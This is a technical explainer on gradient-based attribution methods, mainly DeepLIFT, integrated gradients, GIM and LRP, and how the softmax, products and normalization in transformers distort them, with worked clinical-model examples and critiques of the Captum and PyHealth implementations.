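The two methods give the same scores when a network applies one nonlinear function to one weighted sum. For example, the average slope of a ReLU along the straight line from the reference to the input is Δy/Δx, which is the Rescale multiplier. The methods can give different scores when nonlinear functions are stacked, because DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope separately and multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network.

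Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that the straight line is the only path from the reference input to the real one that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the function and have the same values. Other paths also give complete scores.

### Implementation invariance

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. An attribution method has implementation invariance if two such networks always receive the same scores. The following two networks give the same output for every input:

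- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) both output 1, and at the reference input (0, 0) both output 0. The scores are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), network A | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), network B | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In network A, the input of the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5, which halves the contributions of both features. Network B subtracts the 1 earlier, inside the ReLU for x₁. That ReLU reduces the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2, and the last ReLU leaves both contributions unchanged. Both sets of scores add up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them.

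Integrated gradients gives the same scores for A and B, because it uses only the gradients of the whole function, which are the same for both. Multiplying the gradients of the individual stages gives the gradient of the whole function, however a programmer divides it into stages. DeepLIFT's multipliers are guaranteed to multiply correctly only in a single chain of units, where the differences at the middle units cancel. Where several signals meet, the way DeepLIFT splits the score between them depends on the stage at which the network combines them.

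Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could produce either version by chance, for instance because of the random starting weights. Two hospitals could then have models that make the same prediction for every patient but get different explanations. This would probably bother a doctor who wants to know which entries drove a prediction, though it might not bother someone studying how one particular network does its calculations.

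### Sensitivity to the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested attribution methods that change the rules of backpropagation. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, starting from the last layer. This changes the output, so an explanation of the output should change too. For most of the methods, the heatmap stayed nearly the same, but DeepLIFT's changed.

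Most of the methods that fail pass back only positive contributions, or nearly so. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting vector toward the same direction, so the last layer can change the overall size of the scores but not their pattern. DeepLIFT avoids this because of its Linear rule. Even when DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately, the rule counts a negative difference multiplied by a negative weight as a positive contribution, so the two kinds mix at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. All their networks were convolutional, so the test did not involve attention.

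### Choosing a reference input

Changing the reference input can reverse the sign of an attribution score. Suppose a linear model of risk has the logit 0.02 × heart rate − 0.05 × oxygen saturation, and a patient has a heart rate of 110 and a saturation of 90%. With zeros as the reference input, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give heart rate a score of 2.2 and saturation −4.5, as though the patient's low oxygen had reduced her risk. A doctor can only use a comparison with a healthy person's values, such as 70 and 98. With those as the reference, both methods give scores of 0.8 and 0.4, so both findings raise the risk.

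For images, a black picture is often acceptable. For text and medical codes there is no obvious neutral input, and people have tried several:

- The zero vector in place of every embedding, which Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for text. It is easy to use, but no token has this embedding, so the model has never seen it.
- The padding token, which fills up short sequences. Models usually learn to ignore it or never attend to it at all, so its embedding may mean little.
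- The mask token, which is familiar to models like BERT, but not as a whole text of masks.
- A space or a period, which is a real token, but one that the model may use to detect where a sentence ends.
- The token for unknown codes, which is the default for medical codes in PyHealth, the open-source toolkit behind the benchmark by Fan and colleagues. For continuous values, the default is 0.01, and the documentation advises users to supply a neutral clinical state where zeros are not meaningful.
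- The average embedding. Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026), in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, compute it from the validation data, so that the points between the reference input and the real one stay close to typical records. On models of heart failure and early death, it gave integrated gradients higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency.

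Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output for the reference input is near zero, so that the scores are easier to read as shares of the prediction itself. That check would not have caught the oxygen saturation problem, because the invented model outputs exactly 0 when its inputs are all zero.

A feature that has the same value in the real and reference inputs gets a score of 0 by definition. Separator tokens in a BERT model therefore get a score of 0 if the reference input keeps them, however much the model relies on them, but they can get large scores if it replaces them. The reference input also normally has as many positions as the real one, so neither method can credit a record's length, even if the model has learned that long records belong to sicker patients.

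DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against many reference inputs and averages the scores. Deng and colleagues note that averaging makes it less likely that one reference input dominates the result. For a hospital model, the reference inputs could be the records of other patients. The name DeepSHAP refers to Shapley values, which DeepLIFT approximates if "adding" a feature means changing it from its reference value to its real value.

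tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, the guide to a software package for DNA models, shows the effect. The author put two copies of the same pattern into a sequence and used shuffled versions of that sequence as reference inputs. With one shuffle, several positions in a copy scored 0 because the shuffled sequence happened to have the same letter there. As the number of shuffles rose to 50, the scores of the two copies became more alike, and each additional shuffle mattered less. The author doubts that anyone knows the best reference input, partly because there is no clear way to test one.

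### DeepLIFT at the softmax

Applying integrated gradients to a transformer requires choosing only the reference input and the number of steps. DeepLIFT requires further decisions because its Rescale rule doesn't cover nonlinear functions of several variables, such as the softmax. The 2017 paper lists recurrent networks and maximum operations as open questions.

In the attention head from the first section, scores of 2 for "effusion" and 0 for "ambulatory" gave weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and an output of 0.76. If the reference run keeps the same values but sets both scores to 0, both weights are 0.50 and the output is 0. The weight of "ambulatory" is then 0.38 lower in the real run than in the reference run, although its own score is the same in both. A Rescale rule that treats each position separately would have to divide −0.38 by 0. Using the gradient as the multiplier instead doesn't help,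 because it is then multiplied by a score difference of 0.

Only the score of "effusion" changed, so it should get the full 0.76. Half of this comes from the rise in its own weight, and the other half from the fall in the weight of "ambulatory". A rule that works position by position can't see the second half. Here is what four treatments of the softmax give in this example:

| Treatment of the softmax | Contribution of the "effusion" score | Contribution of the "ambulatory" score |
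|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0 |
| Gradient times difference | 0.42 | 0 |
| Rescale, position by position | 0.38 | 0 |
| Softmax divided into simpler steps, with a rule for each | 0 | 0 |

People have used the last three under the name DeepLIFT.

In an early attempt, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) applied DeepLIFT to a BERT model that finds answers in a paragraph. They took the most probable first and last words of the answer as the outputs to explain. They had to write the backward pass themselves because the PyTorch library did not let them attach rules to modules as complex as BERT's, and they changed the propagation algorithm to save memory. Their seminar report from Saarland University, *Whatcha lookin' at?*, doesn't give their rules for the softmax or for products, so a reader can't tell which version of DeepLIFT produced the results.

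The results are heatmaps for each of the 12 layers. In the heatmaps for a question about when Beyoncé became popular, the early layers highlighted separators and punctuation, the middle layers no longer highlighted the word "beyonce", and the output highlighted the answer, "late 1990s". Arkhangelskaia and Dutta interpret this as a shift of attention that resembles human reasoning. But their scores measure contributions to the answer, not attention, and they ran no faithfulness test, so the resemblance makes the heatmaps plausible but not necessarily faithful.

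### What current software does

Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for PyTorch, offers only the Rescale version of DeepLIFT. In attention layers, how Captum handles the softmax depends on how the programmer wrote the model. If the softmax is a separate module, Captum divides the change in each attention weight by the change in the same position's score (the third row of the table). If the model calls softmax as a function, Captum breaks it into a shift, an exponential, a sum and a division (the fourth row).

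The total of 0 in the fourth row comes from the shift. To avoid very large numbers, software subtracts the largest attention score from all of them before taking exponentials. The scores (2, 0) become (0, −2), while the reference scores (0, 0) stay the same. The shifted score of "effusion" is therefore 0 in both runs, and Captum's rule gives it a multiplier of 0. The shifted score of "ambulatory" is 2 lower than in the reference run, but its original score is the same in both runs, so its contribution is also 0. Any token with the largest attention score in both runs likewise gets no credit for its effect through the softmax, although it can still get credit through its value vector.

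When both factors of a product change, Captum multiplies the change in each by the average of the other's real and reference values. If a query rises from 0 to 2 and a key from 0 to 1, their product rises from 0 to 2. The query gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the key gets 1 × 1 = 1, so the scores add up to the product's change. Gradient times difference would give 2 to each, for a total of 4. According to the comments in Captum's code, its rule for elementwise products and divisions is the same as in DeepExplainer, the DeepLIFT-based tool in the SHAP package.

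Captum has no rule for layer normalization, so it uses the ordinary gradient there. It also has no rule for the single PyTorch function that performs the whole attention computation, so a model that uses this function gets ordinary gradients throughout its attention layers.

This violates implementation invariance, because two programmers can write the same transformer with the same weights and get different scores. The function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) is a simple example. If the programmer calls PyTorch's minimum function, Captum gives 0.5 to each feature. If the programmer writes x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Captum gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

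PyHealth has fewer rules. It applies Rescale to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh modules and uses ordinary gradients everywhere else. PyHealth's transformer blocks contain none of these three modules. Their feed-forward part uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the rest consists of matrix products, softmax and layer normalization. PyHealth's DeepLIFT therefore uses ordinary gradients throughout those blocks, and a feature's score is essentially the gradient times the feature's difference from the reference input. If Fan and colleagues ran this version of the code, their DeepLIFT results for the transformer are little evidence of how well the 2017 algorithm works.

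PyHealth's code also has a problem with ReLU. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by a correction factor that should turn it into the Rescale multiplier, but if the gradient is 0, the result is 0 whatever the factor. For the two effusion notes, the ReLU is off at the real input, so the code returns 0 and 0, even though DeepLIFT was meant to handle this case.

### The completeness check

Users can detect many of these problems without reading the code by adding up the attribution scores and comparing the sum with F(x) − F(x⁰). Captum returns the difference on request as the "convergence delta", and tangermeme automatically warns users when it is too large.

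In the tangermeme tutorial, a DNA model with correct rules for every layer had gaps between about 0.0000002 and 0.000001 on an ordinary processor. On a graphics processor, which was less exact, the gaps reached 0.0005. Switching off the rule for ReLU raised them to between 1.8 and 12. The tutorial advises comparing the gap with the size of the prediction, because a gap of 0.0001 hardly matters for a prediction above 0.1 but matters a great deal for a prediction of 0.0001. It also recommends repeating a suspicious case on an ordinary processor to see whether the gap shrinks. A large gap often means that the network contains an operation for which the software has no rule, or that dropout, which randomly disables units during training, was left on.

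In the softmax example, all three versions of DeepLIFT would fail the check, with gaps of 0.34, 0.38 and 0.76. In a full transformer, errors from different layers can partly cancel, so a small gap is less reassuring there than in a single layer.

The check is also useful for integrated gradients, where a gap usually means too few steps. Normalization can make the gap surprisingly large. For example, root-mean-square normalization of the vector (3, 4) gives a first output of 0.85. That output is the same for (0.3, 0.4) and (0.03, 0.04), so if the reference input is the zero vector, almost the entire change happens very close to zero. With 50 evenly spaced steps, each taken at its midpoint, the two components get scores of about 3.19 and −3.19, which add up to 0 instead of 0.85. More steps help only once they are fine enough to reach the tiny region where the change occurs. A reference input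 away from zero, such as the average embedding, avoids this problem.

PyHealth multiplies all the scores by whatever factor makes their sum correct, so users can't check the scores by adding them up afterward. In the softmax example, this would turn 0.42 into 0.76, which happens to be right because only one score changed. With several features, the adjustment preserves the proportions between their scores, including any errors in them. It can even reverse the ranking. If the raw scores are 0.3 and −0.5 and the output rose by 0.4, the raw sum is −0.2 and the factor is −2, so the final scores are −0.6 and 1.0. Their sum is correct, but the feature that the method had found to lower the output is now the main reason for its rise. Users therefore need the sum from before the adjustment to check the scores. If that sum is practically 0, as it is for the two effusion notes, PyHealth leaves the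 scores unchanged, and the gap between their sum and the change in output stays visible.

A correct DeepLIFT calculation must pass the check, but scores that pass can still be unfaithful. For networks A and B, the scores (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) both pass, as do (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) for the minimum function. A method could even assign the whole difference to the first token of every text and pass each time.

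## How products, normalization and softmax mislead gradient-based scores

DeepLIFT software uses the ordinary gradient for operations it has no rule for, so any errors in that gradient carry over to DeepLIFT. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) trace a separate error to each of three operations: products of two signals, normalization and the softmax. They posted the paper in May 2025 and have since revised it under the title *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

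### Products count a contribution twice

Suppose a model has a single feature, X = 3. It multiplies X by 4 to get a query and by 5 to get a key, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and the attention score is 180. If X were 0, the attention score would be 0. X should therefore get an attribution of 180, but gradient-times-input gives it 360.

The attention score is the product of the query, 4X, and the key, 5X, which is 20X². At X = 3, its gradient is 40X = 120, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives X an attribution of 360. Backpropagation adds the contributions from two paths. The query path contributes 4 · 3 · 15 = 180, with the key held at 15, and the key path contributes 5 · 3 · 12 = 180, with the query held at 12. Each contribution equals the full score of 180, so the attribution counts the score twice.

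Edin and colleagues correct this by halving the gradient at the product, so each route contributes 90 and X gets 180. They took this rule from AttnLRP, an LRP variant that splits relevance equally between a product's two factors.

Halving the gradient at every product can easily change which tokens rank highest, because it shrinks the gradient more along some routes through a transformer than others. The residual connection carries a vector past the attention part without multiplying it by another signal, so that route keeps its full gradient. A value vector goes through one product, with its attention weight. Queries and keys go through two, because their product determines the attention weights, which then multiply the values. As the comments in PyHealth's code for GIM explain, the halving therefore divides the gradient for values by 2 and the gradient for queries and keys by 4. Over three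 blocks, a route that passes through the values each time keeps an eighth of its original gradient.

Integrated gradients avoids the double counting without a special rule. The gradient of 20X² averages 60 as X goes from 0 to 3, so X gets a score of 60 × 3 = 180. Captum's DeepLIFT rule for products also avoids double counting. With reference values of 0, it gives the query and the key 90 each, as halving does. PyHealth's DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient, so it counts the product twice.

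Dividing by 2 is a crude correction that Edin and colleagues call an oversimplification. Suppose the query of 12 comes from one token and the key of 15 from another. Removing either token reduces the attention score from 180 to 0, but halving gives each token only 90. The two scores add up to the tokens' joint effect, but each understates the effect of removing that token alone.

### Normalization enlarges whatever remains

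Removing one component of a vector shrinks the divisor in normalization, so the remaining components become larger, as in the earlier example of (3, 4). Removing an attention head's output from a model usually has the same effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how much this can hide. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. Suppose the head directly adds D to that logit and its replacement adds nothing. One would expect the logit to fall by D. If the divisor is S before the replacement and S′ after it, and no later layer reacts, the change is actually

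Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit − (S/S′) · D

In an invented example, the logit is 20, the head's direct contribution is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.40 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11. The 2% change in the divisor cancels most of the head's contribution because it rescales the entire logit, not just the head's part.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a million tokens of the model's training text. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. For another head in the same layer, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct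 contribution to that logit was positive. In this model, only normalization can change in response to a head in the last layer, so it must have caused the rise.

Across several models, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda warn that this number is imprecise, because the effect varies widely between tokens and they had to cap each token's share at 0 and 100%. They call any such compensation self-repair, although they think the part due to normalization is a side effect of the arithmetic. They also found a second mechanism in the feed-forward layers, where some neurons partly cancel an earlier head's output and stop when the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3.

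Normalization makes the gradient-times-input scores of a vector's components always add up to 0, because scaling the whole vector doesn't change the normalized output. For the vector (3, 4), the first output is 0.85, and its scores are 0.54 for the 3 and −0.54 for the 4. Treating the divisor as a constant 3.54 during backpropagation instead gives scores of 0.85 and 0, which add up to the output.

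However, raising the second component lowers the first output, and this fix gives the component no score for that effect because it freezes the divisor.

### Softmax and attention self-repair

Suppose a patient's record has two notes about the same effusion and an entry about her diet. At the position used for the prediction, the query is 2 and the keys are 3, 3 and 0. The attention scores are then 6, 6 and 0, so the attention weights are about 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the values are 1, 1 and 0, the head's output is about 1.

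If the first note's attention score is removed by setting it so low that the note gets no weight, the softmax moves that weight to the second note. The weights become 0, 1 and 0, and the output is still 1. Removing only the second note's score has no effect either. The output drops to 0 only when both scores are removed and the diet entry gets all the weight. When one attention score falls, the softmax shifts weight to positions with similar values, and the output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

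They also prove that the gradient misses the two attention scores. Let sⱼ be the attention score of position j, wⱼ its attention weight and z the output being explained. Let gₖ be ∂z/∂wₖ, the rate at which z changes with the weight on position k. Raising sⱼ slightly increases wⱼ at the rate wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) and decreases each other weight wₖ at the rate wⱼwₖ. Multiplying these rates by the corresponding g and adding them up gives

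∂z/∂sⱼ = wⱼ(1 − wⱼ)gⱼ − wⱼ Σₖ wₖgₖ  (sum over k ≠ j)

Because the weights sum to 1, 1 − wⱼ is the total weight on the other positions. Substituting this gives

∂z/∂sⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The sum compares position j with every other position. A term is close to 0 if position k gets almost no weight, or if gₖ equals gⱼ, meaning the two positions affect z equally per unit of weight. If all the positions that the head attends to carry the same information in this sense, the sum is close to 0. For the first note, the calculation is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0.

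This happens when the value vectors change this output by the same amount, even if the vectors differ. Two notes could therefore be interchangeable for predicting death but quite different for predicting length of stay.

The gradient also vanishes for a different reason when a single position has nearly all the weight. With attention scores of 10 and 0, the weights are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the gradient for either score is almost 0 because the softmax is saturated, much like the ReLU in the earlier examples. Removing the first score still changes the output, because all the weight moves to the other position. *EAP-GP*, a 2025 paper about finding which parts of a language model produce a given behavior, also treats zero gradients and saturation as separate reasons why gradient-based methods fail. Some fixes help with only one of them. AtP*, an earlier method that Edin and colleagues discuss,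 helps with saturation by estimating the effect of a large change in an attention score instead of a tiny one. It doesn't help in the example with two notes, where even removing one score completely has no effect.

Self-repair doesn't reduce a token's whole attribution score to 0, because the token still gets credit through its value. Each note has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, so it gets 0.5 this way. The gradient misses the credit for directing attention to the notes, some of which belongs to the token that supplied the query. If the query went from 2 to 0, all three attention scores would be 0, each weight would be a third, and the output would fall from 1 to 0.67. Yet the gradient with respect to the query is only about 0.004.

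### Self-repair in language models

To find out how often real models meet the conditions of the proof, Edin and colleagues examined sets of attention weights, each from one head at one position. They kept the sets in which at least two positions had substantial weight and computed g for those positions. They counted a set as a case of self-repair if the standard deviation of g was less than 0.1 times its mean. They found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average. They chose the threshold by trial but say their findings also hold with 0.05 and 0.2.

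These cases make up a small share of a language model's sets of attention weights. LLaMA-3.2 1B, one of the models in the study, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so an input of 200 tokens produces about 100,000 sets. Even 1,200 cases would be about 1% of them. However, many of the remaining sets may have little to do with the output.

In a second experiment, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest attention scores in a set, one at a time and then together. For the two notes, removing either one has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1. In LLaMA-3.2 1B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the single effects. Results were similar for Gemma-2 2B, LLaMA-3.2 3B and two Qwen-2.5 models, and the team saw the same kind of interaction among three attention scores.

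They measured these effects as changes in Σₖ wₖgₖ, a linear estimate of the head's contribution to the output. They did not rerun the rest of the model, because later layers might also have compensated. The experiment therefore isolates the softmax but does not show how much the model's answer would have changed.

### How GIM changes backpropagation

GIM runs the model normally, so its predictions stay the same. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

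- At the softmax, it divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the attention weights and uses these flatter weights in the gradient formula.
- At normalization, it treats the divisor as a constant.
- At products, it halves the gradient. This applies to queries times keys, attention weights times values, and the gates that many newer models have in their feed-forward part.

It then multiplies the resulting gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and a reference token's embedding. Edin and colleagues use a space as the reference token.

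In the example with two notes, the attention scores of 6, 6 and 0 become 3, 3 and 0 in the backward pass, which raises the weight of the diet entry from 0.001 to 0.024. Since the diet entry's value differs from those of the notes, the terms in the sum cancel less completely, and the gradient for each note's attention score rises from 0.0006 to 0.012. If the diet entry had the same value as the notes, the gradient would correctly be 0 at any temperature, because changing the attention scores could not affect the output.

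The higher temperature also changes gradients where there is no self-repair. In the earlier head with "effusion" and "ambulatory", the attention scores were 2 and 0 and the values were 1 and −1, so the two tokens carried opposite information. A temperature of 2 raises the gradient for the "effusion" score from 0.21 to 0.39. Multiplying this by the score's change of 2 gives 0.79, much closer to the true change of 0.76 than the 0.42 from the ordinary gradient. Any gain in faithfulness from the temperature may therefore come partly from correcting for saturation. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the temperature has several effects and that they can't conclusively attribute the improvement to self-repair.

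### Which of the three changes matters

Edin and colleagues tested each change by removing it from GIM and by adding it alone to gradient-times-input. They measured comprehensiveness by replacing tokens with spaces, from the highest score to the lowest, and averaging the relative drop in the output over all the steps. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient-times-input and 0.69 for GIM. The table shows what the individual changes did:

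| Change | Comprehensiveness when added alone to gradient-times-input | Comprehensiveness when removed from GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen normalization | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Halving at products | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Higher softmax temperature | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Removing frozen normalization lowers the score by 0.33, removing the halving by 0.24, and removing the softmax change by only 0.01. The scores for single changes have standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.11, so the last difference is negligible. The softmax change corrects for attention self-repair, which is the paper's main discovery, but it adds the least here.

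Results at different temperatures suggest that this is not limited to one model and dataset. A temperature of 1 turns the softmax change off. In tests of five models each on FEVER, SciFact (scientific claims), movie reviews and tweets, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased comprehensiveness in 12 of the 20 comparisons and lowered it in six. The average gain was less than 0.01, and sufficiency also improved by only about 0.01 on average.

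At a temperature of 100, the backward pass uses nearly equal weights for all positions, no matter where the model attended. You might expect this to do serious damage. But for LLaMA-3.2 1B on FEVER, comprehensiveness was 0.60 at a temperature of 1, 0.62 at 2 and 0.60 at 100. For this model, it seems to matter little how the softmax gradient is calculated, at least once the other two corrections are in place. (The published results for temperatures of 1.5 and 2.5 are identical on several datasets while those for 2 are different, which looks like a copying error.)

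For one model, Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the higher temperature made sufficiency worse on all four datasets and comprehensiveness worse on three. Its gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models, but Edin and colleagues could not establish whether that was the reason.

The softmax change, added alone to gradient-times-input, raised comprehensiveness in 11 of 30 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in 15. Freezing normalization alone raised it in 16, and halving alone raised it in 22. Edin and colleagues conclude that the combined effect of the changes far exceeds the sum of their individual effects. On BoolQ, this is true for four of the five models. For the fifth, LLaMA-3.2 1B, the individual gains of 0.32, 0.20 and 0.17 add up to more than the combined gain of 0.51.

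Even freezing normalization doesn't always help. For Qwen-2.5 3B on BoolQ, it worsened comprehensiveness from 0.67 to 0.61 but improved sufficiency from 0.39 to 0.23.

At least two things could explain why the softmax change adds so little. First, tokens that lose credit through self-repair still get credit through their values, which may be enough to rank them correctly. Second, the change affects every attention head, and those with self-repair may be too few to affect the final ranking much. The ablation study can't distinguish between these explanations.

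### Does self-repair explain DeepLIFT's failures?

Fan and colleagues, whose clinical benchmark includes cases where DeepLIFT did worse than a random ranking on attention-based models, write that this "likely" results from a conflict between DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer design and self-repair. They did not test this explanation, which depends on five claims:

1. Attention self-repair is common in the clinical models. Edin and colleagues found it in language models with at least a billion parameters. Fan and colleagues did not look for it in theirs, though it is plausible, since medical records repeat the same facts many times.
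2. Self-repair makes the gradient for the affected attention scores vanish. Edin and colleagues proved this for positions that carry the same information.
3. DeepLIFT misses these attention scores as well. The proof doesn't cover DeepLIFT, and the answer depends on the software.
4. The missing credit is large enough to ruin the ranking. For DeepLIFT, this is untested. The closest evidence is GIM's ablation study, which points the other way.
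5. Other errors don't explain the failures equally well. This is also untested.

The two-note example shows how much the software matters. Suppose all three attention scores are 0 in the reference run and the values are the same in both runs. The output then rises from 0.67 to 1.00, and the two notes should share the 0.33 difference. Every method gives the diet entry 0 because its attention score doesn't change.

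| Method | Contribution of each note's attention score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 |
| Captum's DeepLIFT, softmax as a separate module | 0.17 |
| Captum's DeepLIFT, softmax called as a function | 0 |
| PyHealth's DeepLIFT, before its final rescaling | 0.00 |

When the softmax is a separate module, Captum gives each note's attention score full credit for the rise in its attention weight from 0.33 to 0.50, so the flat gradient doesn't distort the result. When the model calls softmax as a function, Captum returns 0 because of the way it subtracts the largest score, as described in the previous section, not because of self-repair. Only PyHealth's version, which uses the ordinary gradient at the softmax, fails in the way Fan and colleagues suggest.

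But PyHealth's version also uses the ordinary gradient at products and layer normalization. In GIM's ablation study on BoolQ, errors at those two operations did far more harm than the error at the softmax. Other possible causes are the choice of reference input and PyHealth's final rescaling, which can reverse a ranking. Self-repair is therefore one of several possible explanations, and probably not the strongest. Someone could test this by correcting one operation at a time in DeepLIFT and running it on the same clinical models.

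GIM also sometimes lost to a random ranking in the clinical benchmark, and Fan and colleagues suggest that its benefits may only appear in much larger transformers. However, Edin and colleagues multiply each token's gradient by its embedding or by the embedding's difference from a reference input, while the current PyHealth code for GIM only adds up the gradient's components. It therefore computes a corrected gradient but not a contribution. On StageNet, a recurrent clinical model without attention or layer normalization, none of GIM's three changes applies, so PyHealth's version is just the plain gradient. If Fan and colleagues used this version, their GIM results are weak evidence for or against self-repair.

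### Single or joint effects

An attribution score of 0 through the softmax is partly justified for either note, because changing that note's key alone from 3 to 0 would lower the head's output by only about 0.001. Edin and colleagues ask whether a gradient should estimate this effect of changing one attention score or the joint effect of changing all the attention scores that can substitute for each other.

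They favor the joint effect and defend it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Removing just one shot would not have saved him, but both soldiers are responsible.

They do not extend this to backups that contribute only once something else has been removed. In their example, cancer was not a cause of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's death, even if he would have died of it later had he survived the shooting in Sarajevo. In the patient's record, both notes should get credit because they have substantial weight when the model makes its prediction, but the diet entry should not, because it gets weight only after the notes are removed.

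Rushing and Nanda raise a similar question about whole attention heads but don't settle it. They ask whether a missing head was irrelevant, or important but compensated for, when the rest of the model fully makes up for it.

Estimating the joint effect makes sense if a change to the input affects all the interacting attention scores, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes this. The assumption fits the token that supplies the query, because changing the query changes every attention score at that position. Removing this token can therefore lower the output considerably even when the gradient for each individual score is 0. The assumption fits a single note less well, because its key affects only one attention score at that position.

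The right choice therefore depends on what the user wants to know. A doctor who asks whether the prediction would have been different without this note needs the effect of removing it alone, which is close to 0 here. If she asks what evidence the model relied on, the answer should include both notes. Comprehensiveness favors scores that credit both, because it removes the top-scored features together. Edin and colleagues used it to evaluate GIM, so correcting for self-repair should have improved the results, but the gain was small.

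## Layer-wise relevance propagation rules for attention

GIM's rule of halving the gradient at products comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015. LRP takes the value of one output, usually a logit, and passes it back through the network layer by layer. The amount that reaches a unit is its relevance, and the relevance of each input feature is its attribution score. Each kind of layer needs its own rule for splitting relevance among its inputs. The two main proposals for attention layers differ on whether queries and keys should get any relevance.

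### The epsilon rule and conservation

Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum zⱼ, and cᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to that sum, meaning the input's value times its fixed weight. The epsilon rule gives each input relevance in proportion to its contribution:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · R(zⱼ)

For example, let z = 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The contributions are 6 and −2, so z is 4. If z has a relevance of 8 and ε is 0, x₁ gets 6/4 · 8 = 12 and x₂ gets −2/4 · 8 = −4. These sum to 8, the relevance of z.

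The small number ε keeps the division stable. If the contributions are 5 and −4.99, their sum z is only 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into scores of 500 and −499. Setting ε = 0.1 reduces the scores to 45.5 and −45.4, but they then add up to 0.09 instead of 1, which is why software uses a tiny ε.

A function of one variable, such as ReLU, passes all its relevance to its only input. These two rules keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Conservation is stricter than completeness, which only compares the final scores with the output. Constants inside the network also receive relevance, so the features' scores add up to the output only when the constants' share is included.

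In its basic form, LRP divides up the output itself rather than its difference from a reference output, as DeepLIFT does. This avoids the difficult choice of a reference input, but it can produce misleading scores. In the example of the two effusion notes, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and both features are 1. The ReLU outputs 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. LRP gives the constant all the relevance and each note 0, whereas DeepLIFT gives each note 0.5. In the linear risk model with heart rate and oxygen saturation, LRP gives the low saturation a score of −4.5, the same misleading score that DeepLIFT gives with zeros as the reference input.

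### How attention and normalization break conservation

For weighted sums, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives the same scores as gradient-times-input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence to check a transformer layer by layer, and finds that gradient-times-input fails to conserve relevance in two places, the attention head and layer normalization.

The attention head from the first section shows the problem. Its query is 2, the keys of "effusion" and "ambulatory" are 1 and 0, their values are 1 and −1, and the output is 0.76. Gradient-times-input gives the two values 0.88 and −0.12, which already add up to the output. It also gives 0.42 to the query and 0.42 to the key of "effusion", which brings the total to 1.60, more than twice the output.

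The excess of 0.84 is twice the covariance between attention scores and values, with each position counted according to its attention weight. Ali and colleagues derive this term for the general case, under the simplifying assumption that scores and inputs average 0:

total relevance of the inputs = total relevance of the outputs + 2 Σᵢ Covᵢ(s, x) · ∂f/∂oᵢ

Here oᵢ is the head's output at position i, x stands for the vectors that the head averages, and f is the model's output. The covariance is rarely 0, because the model also computes the attention scores from x. As a result, gradient-times-input gives some heads too much weight in the explanation and others too little.

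Layer normalization does the opposite and makes relevance disappear. If Var is the variance of the vector's components and δ is the small constant that the software adds to avoid dividing by zero, the fraction of relevance that survives is

1 − Var / (Var + δ)

With typical values of 1 for Var and 0.000001 for δ, one millionth of the relevance is left. The individual scores remain nonzero, but the positive and negative ones cancel almost exactly, as they did for the vector (3, 4) in the previous section.

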